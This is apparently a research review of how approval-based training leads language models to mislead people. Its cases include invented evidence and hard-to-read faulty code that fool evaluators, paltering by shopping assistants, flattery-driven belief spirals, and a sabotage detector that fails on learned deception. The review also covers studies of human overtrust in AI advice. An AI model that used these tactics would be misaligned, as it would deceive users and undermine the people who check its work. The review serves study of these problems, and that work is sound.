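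This kind of filter removes the bad conversations that the judge recognises and leaves the rest in the training data with their good ratings. Training then reinforces whatever harmful behaviour the judge tends to miss. Even where the judge caught most of the problem, as in therapy and politics, the model learned from the borderline replies that got through and later produced plainly harmful ones.

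### Fooling people who are trying to check

Those experiments used no human raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes a model's mistakes harder for real people to catch. They call this effect "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended".

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 words or word fragments, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes with the passage and the argument to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

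For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from human judgements of similar arguments and another on a general reward learned from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. They had too few human judgements to learn a reward for programming. A pilot study had shown that evaluators typically try two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest of each problem's official tests, which numbered 34 on average.

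Training made people approve of the answers more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The clearest measure is how often people accepted an answer that was wrong:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
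| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted wrong answers roughly 60% more often.

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had persuaded them. In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case, the trained model made up a plausible passage full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked out real sentences that seemed to support the wrong answer. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made the problem easy to notice. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were subtler.

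After training, the wrong programs were harder to read, with more tangled structure and fewer labelled parts. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code tested it instead, and the faulty programs passed the three to five tests they wrote. In one pair of faulty programs, the one written before training failed the evaluator's first test. The one written after training passed every test the evaluator tried, although it passed only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier program.

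The evaluators still made an effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each comparison, so the result did not come from a few credulous people. In the most informative check, the researchers instead trained models on whether answers were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and the remaining mistakes misled people far less. The problem therefore came from rewarding answers that look right, not from reinforcement learning itself.

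The reading result is stronger evidence about human feedback than the programming result, because rewarding a model for passing two easy tests encourages it to write programs that pass easy tests. Still, the evaluators wrote their own tests, which the model had never seen.

Other researchers had built a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and it was almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs when a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues improved the detector and tried it on their own programming model, but it did little better than guessing. A tool for finding deliberate sabotage may therefore be no use against errors that have become convincing through a learned habit rather than a plan. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a recent study of invented references, still names Wen and colleagues' paper as its closest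 precedent.

### Indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for talk produced without regard to whether it is true. The term fits an assistant that says whatever earns approval better than "lying" does, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to say something else. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned Frankfurt's idea into a measurement.

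They compare two numbers for each statement. One is *p*, the probability that the model gives to the statement's being true when it answers a multiple-choice question about it. The other is *y*, which is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. With *r* as the correlation between the two,

Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|.

The index is near 0 for an honest model, which answers yes when *p* is high and no when it is low, so *r* is near 1. It is also near 0 for a model that consistently lies, because its answers are reversed and *r* is close to −1. The index approaches 1 only when the model's answers to people are unrelated to those it would give in the multiple-choice test.

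The researchers applied this to shopping assistants from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can see only the prices. The assistant has the product details. A larger language model played the customer and rated the service at the end of the chat, before finding out what the purchase was like. Both papers call training on these ratings RLHF, although no human supplied them. The table shows how often one assistant, based on Llama-3-8B, said that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

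| What the product details showed | Said yes before training | Said yes after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The details don't mention it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 on its scale of 0 to 1. The multiple-choice answers suggest that the model had not become much more confused about the products, but its statements to customers depended less on the information it had. This is the kind of comparison proposed in Section 1 as a substitute for asking what a machine believes.

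Liang and colleagues found that the most damaging habit after training was "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out the risk. They scored each purchase from −1 for a product that lacked the feature to 1 for the cheapest one that had it, with 0 for buying nothing. Before training, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 on this scale, about the same as unsupported claims. After training, the drop was 0.89, the largest for any habit, including outright falsehood. The exact sizes deserve some caution because an AI judge labelled the paltering, and people who labelled the same replies barely agreed with one another.

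The earlier paper included a test with 200 real people, who shopped with the help of an assistant trained on ratings given at the end of the chat. They rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average, but the average fell to 2.65 after they learned whether the product met their requirements. Their regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%. Others used an assistant trained on ratings given after the customer saw a simulated outcome. They rated it 3.69 at the end of the chat and 3.71 after learning the result, and their regret rate was 23%.

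Before people knew the outcomes, they rated the two assistants almost identically. A company that collected star ratings at the end of each chat would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The purchases were imaginary and the replies were prepared in advance, but real shoppers are no better able to judge a television they haven't unpacked.

### Sales, votes and attention

Developers may also reward a model for business results without checking whether customers were satisfied. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the winning version. In a second training method, it also learned to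 predict the simulated audience's comments.

The paper's summary reports that a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. That increase, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, is the most dramatic of ten results. The full set of results for the second version of the training, as labelled by GPT-4o, is more mixed.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
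|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models were told to stick to the facts. Most rose by less than two points, and the tenth, Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, fell. Populist rhetoric isn't necessarily false, and the falsehoods could be very small. In one pitch, a model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, a model raised the reported death toll from 78 to 80.

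El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama, and in 56.2% of 925 comparisons the participants preferred the one written after training, so success with a simulated audience can carry over to a real one. Misrepresentation in those pitches had risen by only about a third of a percentage point, so most of the added appeal must have come from something other than dishonesty.

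The effects are much weaker than in the booking and shopping experiments, probably because false claims add less to the reward. Falsely confirming a booking hides the failure that would have earned a thumbs-down, but a good sales pitch for a watch case can usually win without making up what the case is made of.

### Whether the dishonesty spreads

A shopping assistant that exaggerates is a bigger problem if its dishonesty spreads to other subjects. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested for this kind of spread in a setting close to the therapy experiment. They wrote 50 scenarios in which simulated users talked to an AI therapist, and made some of the users "biased" towards unhealthy wishes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the conversations that the simulated users rated highest, then gave the model a general test of deception unrelated to therapy.

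The original model gave deceptive answers 26.9% of the time, and this rose to 27.9% after training with no biased users. With 10% biased users, the rate was 30.5% or 31.1%, depending on the training method. Hu and colleagues present this as a noticeable increase, but the published percentages imply a test of only about 180 questions, so the smaller of the two rises is about four answers. With 20% biased users, the rates were slightly lower than with 10%. On a separate test of honesty under pressure, one version's score fell from 48.0 to 41.4 with only 5% biased users, which is harder to dismiss. The clearest increase on the deception test came when every user was biased, with one method reaching 36.5%.

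Other evidence also suggests that harmful habits spread to new situations, but only to a limited extent. Williams and colleagues found that these habits often carried over from one of their settings to another but seldom showed up in standard tests. In *RLHS*, the assistant trained on end-of-chat ratings was slightly more sycophantic than the original model on a general test (70.0% compared with 68.5%), while the one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome was slightly less so (66.7%). Models seem to learn mainly what to do in situations similar to those where they were rewarded.

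### What simulated users can prove

One can fairly object that the design of these experiments determined their results. If researchers instruct a simulated patient to reward encouragement, a model trained to please that patient will learn to encourage. The models were also small and far less capable than the assistants people use today.

Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback doesn't represent most users. They argue that it doesn't have to, because the model singled out gullible users even when they were only 2% of the population. The result therefore matters if a few real people sometimes reward bad advice. The researchers add that testing real users would mean repeatedly deploying a harmful model to vulnerable people, which would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

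The reply is reasonable up to a point, since it depends only on such users existing, which is hard to doubt. But the experiments also gave the model tidy descriptions of each user and very consistent ratings. Real users rarely leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, their ratings are noisy, and developers normally combine them with other rewards. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how strong the effect would be in a commercial product.

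There is little evidence on how a model's size affects these harms. Williams and colleagues saw the same kinds of harm in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as their Llama model. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but when they tried training over longer conversations, of up to ten turns, the training was too unstable to show a clear increase. A more capable model could be better at misleading people, but it could also get the answer right more often and earn its reward that way.

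The best evidence from real users comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used heart reactions that people left on replies from the company's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart and added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model in live use, with at least a million prompts for each.

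The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but this was a rise from only about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies. Its score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model also learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in one conversation the model repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

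A needless goodbye is harmless, and Han and colleagues report no deception, but they didn't test for it. They noticed that the reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so that part of the training did little to reward accuracy. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also involved training on real users' reactions, and the updated model flattered people.

Experiments with real people have thus confirmed separate parts of the process. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained on human judgements, shoppers gave good ratings to an assistant they later regretted trusting, and a chatbot trained on real users' heart reactions learned an easy way to get more of them. None of these experiments both trained a model on its own users' reactions and checked whether it then told those users false things.

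## When do people trust an AI system more than it deserves?

Whether someone trusts an assistant too much depends on how often the assistant is right, which people rarely know in ordinary use. Accepting one wrong answer doesn't prove overtrust, because anyone who follows good advice will occasionally follow a bad piece of it. Researchers therefore decide in advance which answers will be wrong, then observe whether people rely on an accurate adviser more than on an inaccurate one. People who do have well-calibrated trust, while those who keep acting on wrong answers regardless are overrelying. These experiments isolate the user's part in being misled, but they can't show how training makes a system misleading.

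### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) published their hypotheses and planned analyses before running the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth scaled down to the same size would be smoother. The questions were hard, and students in the first experiment got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered them again.

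In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up. It argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically.

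| What people saw after each conversation | The fifth question | Switched if the adviser had always been right | If it had been right half the time | If it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Nothing | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| The correct answer | The one they were surest of, and right about | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
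| Nothing | The one they were surest of, and right about | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

People relied less on an adviser with a bad record when they saw the correct answers, but its record made no reliable difference when they didn't. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that bad advisers are more persuasive.

In the last two rows, every adviser defended a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, including those that had been right until then. The 67% who switched after talking to an adviser with a perfect record therefore trusted it too much. Their group had been 95% sure of a correct answer, on average. The first two rows are less surprising, because people who are unsure switch easily. The researchers estimated that about 40% of people in those rows would have switched by chance, compared with about 3% in the last two.

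Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in the adviser was high from the first conversation and fell only when they saw that it had been wrong. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and to trust the adviser more as it proved itself. In the first experiment, the adviser that was always wrong won 56% of its disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In the second experiment, where nobody saw the correct answers, its win rate showed no clear trend.

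Participants who got no feedback still noticed some of the errors. In the third experiment's first four conversations, they accepted 81% of the correct answers the adviser urged on them and 48% of the wrong ones. But doubting some of its answers didn't lead them to doubt the adviser itself. Even with feedback, people's behaviour didn't fully match their opinion of the adviser. Students who had seen it fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still followed it on the fifth question.

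They also couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. When asked whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them, they rated the two explanations almost equally likely. Users of an assistant trained on approval could be confused in the same way. A user who takes its slanted answers for honest mistakes has no reason to expect them to lean towards what she hopes to hear.

Earlier studies found that people could judge a human adviser's quality without feedback, partly by noticing whether the adviser agreed with them on things they already knew. The new experiments deliberately removed that clue. Participants were wrong about half of the questions in the first four conversations, though very sure of their answers, and the adviser agreed with them half the time whatever its accuracy. Real users may judge an assistant better than these participants did, because they know some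 things for certain and can notice when it gets those wrong, though they mostly ask about things they don't know.

### How sure people were beforehand

In all four experiments, people were harder to persuade when they had been more confident in their first answer. Pooling the conversations in which an adviser's record couldn't give away whether it was right this time, Jones and colleagues estimated how often an AI adviser would succeed against people with different starting points:

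| The person's first answer | Persuaded if 50% confident | Persuaded if 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

Confidence did much more to keep people from abandoning correct answers than wrong ones, which suggests that people who know a subject can sometimes spot the flaw in a false argument. Some falsehoods are also hard to defend. GPT-4.5 had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its tenth-day size on day five, when the correct answer is day nine. It gave up in 54% of those conversations.

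This protection is limited, however, because participants were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject got slightly more questions right but were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were slightly less susceptible, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on that scale.

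### Fluent arguments and long explanations

In the third experiment, some participants got only a one-line message giving the supposed correct answer. It changed their minds 17% of the time on the final question, compared with 42% for a conversation. Much of the conversation's effect evidently came from the adviser's arguments.

People were also more likely to accept advice from an AI than from a human in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, who recruited adults online and had some of them advise other participants, while GPT-5 advised the rest. People ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including conversations in which the adviser had agreed with them from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, people switched to the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and to the human adviser's 50% of the time.

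The AI was probably more persuasive than the human advisers mainly because it argued better, rather than because people prefer machines. The researchers didn't tell participants who was advising them, though 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as one. About half of those advised by a person also thought their adviser was an AI, and they were about as likely to be persuaded as those who didn't, so believing that the adviser was a machine doesn't seem to have made much difference. The AI's messages were about four times as long and much more likely to include calculations. The human advisers had no special knowledge, and even when defending a correct answer they made false statements in 35% of conversations, with one claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Someone who knew the subject, such as a physics teacher, might have done as well as the AI.

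A good record also helped the AI adviser more than it helped human advisers. In the final disagreement, people sided with the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to count as a difference.

Jones and colleagues had an AI model label the tactics used in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery and misleading statements were associated with success, while appeals to authority and remarks such as "I get why you'd think that" were associated with failure. When the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message, flattery was the only tactic that still predicted success, with about 2.5 times the odds. The researchers didn't assign tactics at random, so this is a correlation. Flattery can't be essential to persuasion, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered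 people much less often than GPT-4.5 had.

Length alone can raise trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models with explanations of three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are long out of date, but the finding is about readers. Readers were also less confident when an explanation sounded less sure, which is useful if the system sounds unsure when it is likely to be wrong.

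### When people can choose whether to ask

Jones and colleagues made everyone talk to the adviser and didn't pay for correct answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people decide whether to consult an assistant. Their three studies, with 1,372 people in total, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

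Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, each with a short explanation. In the first study, people opened the chat for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

| Condition in the first study | Puzzles solved |
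|---|---|
| No assistant available | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and correct | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 80% figure overstates the harm because it covers only people who chose to ask the assistant. Some of them would have given the tempting answer anyway, since most people without the assistant failed to solve the puzzles. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure because it covers everyone who had access to the assistant, including those who ignored it.

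The assistant also made people surer of themselves, raising average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Confidence didn't reliably fall among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes similar results. In one pair of experiments, people using a language model scored about three points higher on logic problems from law school admission tests, but overestimated their scores by about four points. In another experiment, people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence that an AI system expressed, and the effect continued after the system was removed.

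Shaw and Nave's second study gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle and counted running out of time as a wrong answer. These participants solved fewer puzzles with or without the assistant. But participants who opened the chat followed wrong advice about as often under time pressure (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). When the researchers pooled all three studies, however, people under time pressure were less likely to reject a wrong answer and work out the right one. Time pressure seems to stop people from solving the problem themselves more than it makes them trust the assistant.

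In the third study, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They were more selective about which advice they took, following wrong advice 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for everyone else, and correct advice slightly more often.

| Condition in the third study | Solved without the assistant | Solved when it was wrong | Difference |
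|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | −11.7 points |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | −18.7 points |

Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles overall, but a wrong answer from the AI still lowered their accuracy, relative to working alone, by at least as much as it did without payment and feedback. Because Shaw and Nave always combined the two, we can't tell from their study which one helped. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback changed people's reliance without any payment, which suggests that feedback matters on its own.

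### Warmth and the decision to check

In both sets of experiments, people had to judge the advice unaided, whereas at home they could look it up. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins). Three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. People could search the web or ask other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

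Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for every question, and 63 visited none. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot follow-up questions.

People who used ordinary websites didn't get more answers right, although people who tended to consult other AI systems did. Websites may not have helped because Yazan and colleagues had picked the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading results on the web, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm them. People who felt familiar with a topic were also more likely to accept a wrong answer about it.

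Half of the participants saw the answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high as the other group's, but warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked answers or on how many questions they got right. The researchers stress that warmth increased agreement significantly only when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimated effect was almost as large when it was right and narrowly missed the usual threshold. Warmth may make people somewhat more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong, but the study is too small to settle this.

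Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warmer made it less accurate. Yazan and colleagues changed only the tone and kept the facts the same, so the effect they found, if it is real, would compound the problem of any extra errors.

Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more consulted the assistant more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In a survey of 319 office and other knowledge workers that Koch reviews, those with more faith in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task, as did Yazan and colleagues, so relying on the assistant may have raised people's trust or led them to report more of it to justify what they had just done.

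### People can learn when they see outcomes

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched an animation of coloured dots for one second. An AI system then named the more common colour and gave its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the system was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally common, so the only useful clue was the confidence score. The system was right half the time, but its scores were too high for some participants and too low for others. For another group, the scores were reversed, so high confidence meant the system was probably wrong.

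| The system's confidence scores | Correct judgements in the first ten rounds | In the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

At first, people faced with the overconfident system accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19%. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation. If *c* is the confidence that the system reports and *v* is how likely a person thinks it is to be right, then

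ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is how much attention the person gives the score. After each round, both change in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. People began with *b* at about 0.6 on average, so when the system reported 50% confidence, they thought it was about 65% likely to be right. This matches the high starting trust that Jones and colleagues found. The outcomes then lowered *b* for the overconfident system and raised it for the underconfident one.

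People found it harder to correct for reversed confidence scores. Late in the experiment, 44% of those shown reversed scores were still right no more than 60% of the time, because they never learned to treat high confidence as a bad sign. Even so, most people corrected for a misleading signal within a few minutes, without any explanation.

The conditions were unusually good for learning. Feedback on every judgement was immediate and certain, the distortion never changed, and nobody argued for the wrong answer. Someone who asks an assistant whether to take a job may wait years to learn whether they chose well, and even then won't know how the other choice would have turned out.

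### When deference makes sense

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an assistant's answers "cognitive surrender", but they add that it is "not inherently irrational". A little algebra shows why. Suppose a user is right with probability *h* on her own and the assistant is right with probability *a*, and she can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. If she follows it a share *s* of the time, her overall accuracy is

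*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *h*.

When an assistant is right more often than its user would be alone, the user does best by always following it. Someone who would solve 46% of the puzzles alone and has an assistant that solves 90% should accept every answer, including the 10% that are wrong. People can therefore follow wrong advice at a high rate and still be behaving sensibly.

Even Shaw and Nave's sabotaged assistant did little overall harm. Across its good and bad answers, people with access to it in the first study solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it. In the third study, people who received payment and feedback solved about as many with the assistant (63.3%) as without it (64.2%). The main problem in the first study was how people judged their own performance, since their confidence rose by about 12 points and their accuracy by only about five.

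Participants may also have already had good reason to trust the assistant. The researchers needed hidden instructions to make it fail half the time. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier models had answered wrongly, but current models answered most of them correctly, so they had to write new trick questions. Experiments with planted errors can make ordinary users look more foolish than they are, because the advice is so much worse than the advice they are used to.

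People also make mistakes when they trust an AI system too little. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they also rejected many correct ones. Koch describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to ignore good advice from an AI system. As assistants become more accurate, rejecting their answers becomes more likely to be a mistake.

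However, the argument for deference holds only if the *a* in the formula is the assistant's accuracy on the kind of question being asked, and users mostly know how it does on questions they can check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant answers 900 factual questions with 97% accuracy and gives 100 opinions on people's own plans, of which half are sound. Its overall accuracy is 92%, and a user who relies on that figure will trust its opinions more than they deserve. If training on approval has slanted an assistant's answers, its errors will cluster on questions where the truth is unwelcome and hard to check.

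The bakery owner from Section 1 was in this position when her assistant praised her plan after tidying her spreadsheet. In the closest experimental parallel, Jones and colleagues had an adviser give four correct answers and then a false one. The correct answers made the false one more persuasive.

The table rates the evidence that each condition leads people to accept wrong answers.

| Condition | Strength of the evidence | Reason for the rating |
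|---|---|---|
| No feedback on outcomes | Strong | Random assignment showed that a bad record reduces reliance only with feedback, though mainly among students in a single session |
| A good record on earlier questions | Fairly strong | A perfect record made AI advisers more persuasive in three experiments, when people could see the correct answers |
| Low confidence in one's own answer | Fairly strong | The link appeared in all four experiments, but people brought their confidence with them |
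| Fluent or long explanations | Fairly strong | Extra length raised confidence without improving judgement, and conversations persuaded more people than bare hints |
| High general trust in AI | Moderate | Several studies found the link, but the main ones measured trust after the task |
| Warm style | Weak | One experiment found more agreement with wrong answers, but no clear loss of accuracy |
| Time pressure | Weak | People solved fewer puzzles but followed wrong advice about as often, and only the pooled analysis suggested an effect |

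## Can careful reasoning protect a user from a flattering assistant?

Many people in the experiments on trust accepted wrong answers that they might have caught by thinking harder. But if flattery would also mislead a perfectly careful thinker, carelessness can't be the whole explanation. To test this, researchers have replaced the human user with a mathematical model of a user who always reasons correctly from her assumptions.

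This ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Someone who is 50% sure of a claim gives it odds of 1 to 1. When new evidence arrives, the reasoner asks how many times more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and multiplies her odds by that number. Suppose her odds of overnight rain are 1 to 1, and wet pavement is three times more likely after a rainy night than after a dry one. Seeing wet pavement raises her odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second, independent clue multiplies the odds again. The right multiplier depends on how the evidence reached her. A report of wet pavement should raise her odds less if it comes from a friend who mentions wet pavements but never dry ones.

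### A conversation with a flatterer

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, put such a reasoner in conversation with a flattering chatbot. In their example, she wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They are safe, but she starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
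2. The bot sees two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of favouring the true answer and a 2/5 chance of favouring the false one.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability *π*, it flatters her by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
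4. The user updates her belief using Bayes' rule.

The bot has no view about vaccines and isn't trying to lead her anywhere. It only validates her latest remark.

A random fact is 1.5 times as likely to suggest danger if vaccines are dangerous as it is if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5). An unsuspecting user thinks the bot always reports a random fact, so she multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5 for each message that suggests danger and divides them by 1.5 for each message that suggests safety. If she starts at 50%, one message suggesting danger takes her to 60%. She reaches 88% when danger messages outnumber safety messages by five, and passes 99% when they outnumber them by 12 (odds of about 130 to 1).

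Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic "delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each value of *π* from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With a bot that never flatters, a spiral requires an unlikely run of misleading facts. The chance is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, even in an endless conversation. The rate was significantly higher when the bot flattered in only 10% of its replies, and it reached 50% when the bot always flattered. In that case, the replies contained no information about vaccines, so the answer she became sure of was random.

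Flattery is dangerous because her belief affects the evidence she receives. If the bot flatters half the time and she is sure of the false answer to degree *p*, the chance that the next message supports that answer is

0.2 + 0.5 × *p*.

At 50% confidence, the chance is 45%, so she tends to drift towards the truth. At 60%, which she reaches after a single misleading message, it is exactly 50%. At 90%, it is 65%, and she tends to become more confident. This bot reinforces an early run of bad luck that an impartial bot would usually correct.

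The researchers also tried a bot that made up random claims instead of flattering ones. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the flattering bot at every value of *π* above zero. Its false claims were as likely to contradict the user as to support her, so they didn't reinforce her mistakes.

### Choosing among true facts

The second set of simulations tested an obvious remedy, which is to stop the bot from making things up. The bot could report only true facts, but could still choose which of the two to mention. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a chatbot that looks up and cites sources but has been trained to win approval. Spirals became less common, but their rate still rose with *π* and was significantly above the baseline from 10% flattery upwards.

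With two facts to choose from, the bot can usually find one that suits the user. Even though vaccines are safe, at least one of the two facts will suggest that they are dangerous 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a single fact chosen at random. If a user keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous and the bot always flatters, most of the true facts it reports will therefore suggest danger.

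The unsuspecting user mistakenly treats a selected fact as a random one. This bot would find a supporting headline 84% of the time if vaccines really were dangerous and 64% of the time if they weren't, so a supporting headline should multiply her odds that they are dangerous by only about 1.3. The bot reports good news only when both headlines are good, so she should then divide her odds by 2.25. She instead uses 1.5 in both cases, which gives too much weight to support and too little to contradiction.

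### Knowing that the bot may flatter

Chandra and colleagues then modelled a user who knows exactly how the bot works, except for how often it flatters. She starts by treating every value of *π* as equally likely, and learns about both the bot and vaccines from the conversation.

| User | Bot | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuspecting | May make things up | Above the baseline from 10% flattery, reaching half of conversations at 100% |
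| Unsuspecting | Reports only true facts | Less common, but above the baseline from 10% flattery |
| Informed | May make things up | Much less common, above the baseline from 10% to 50% flattery, then declining |
| Informed | Reports only true facts | Less common than for the unsuspecting user, but above the baseline from 20% flattery and rising |

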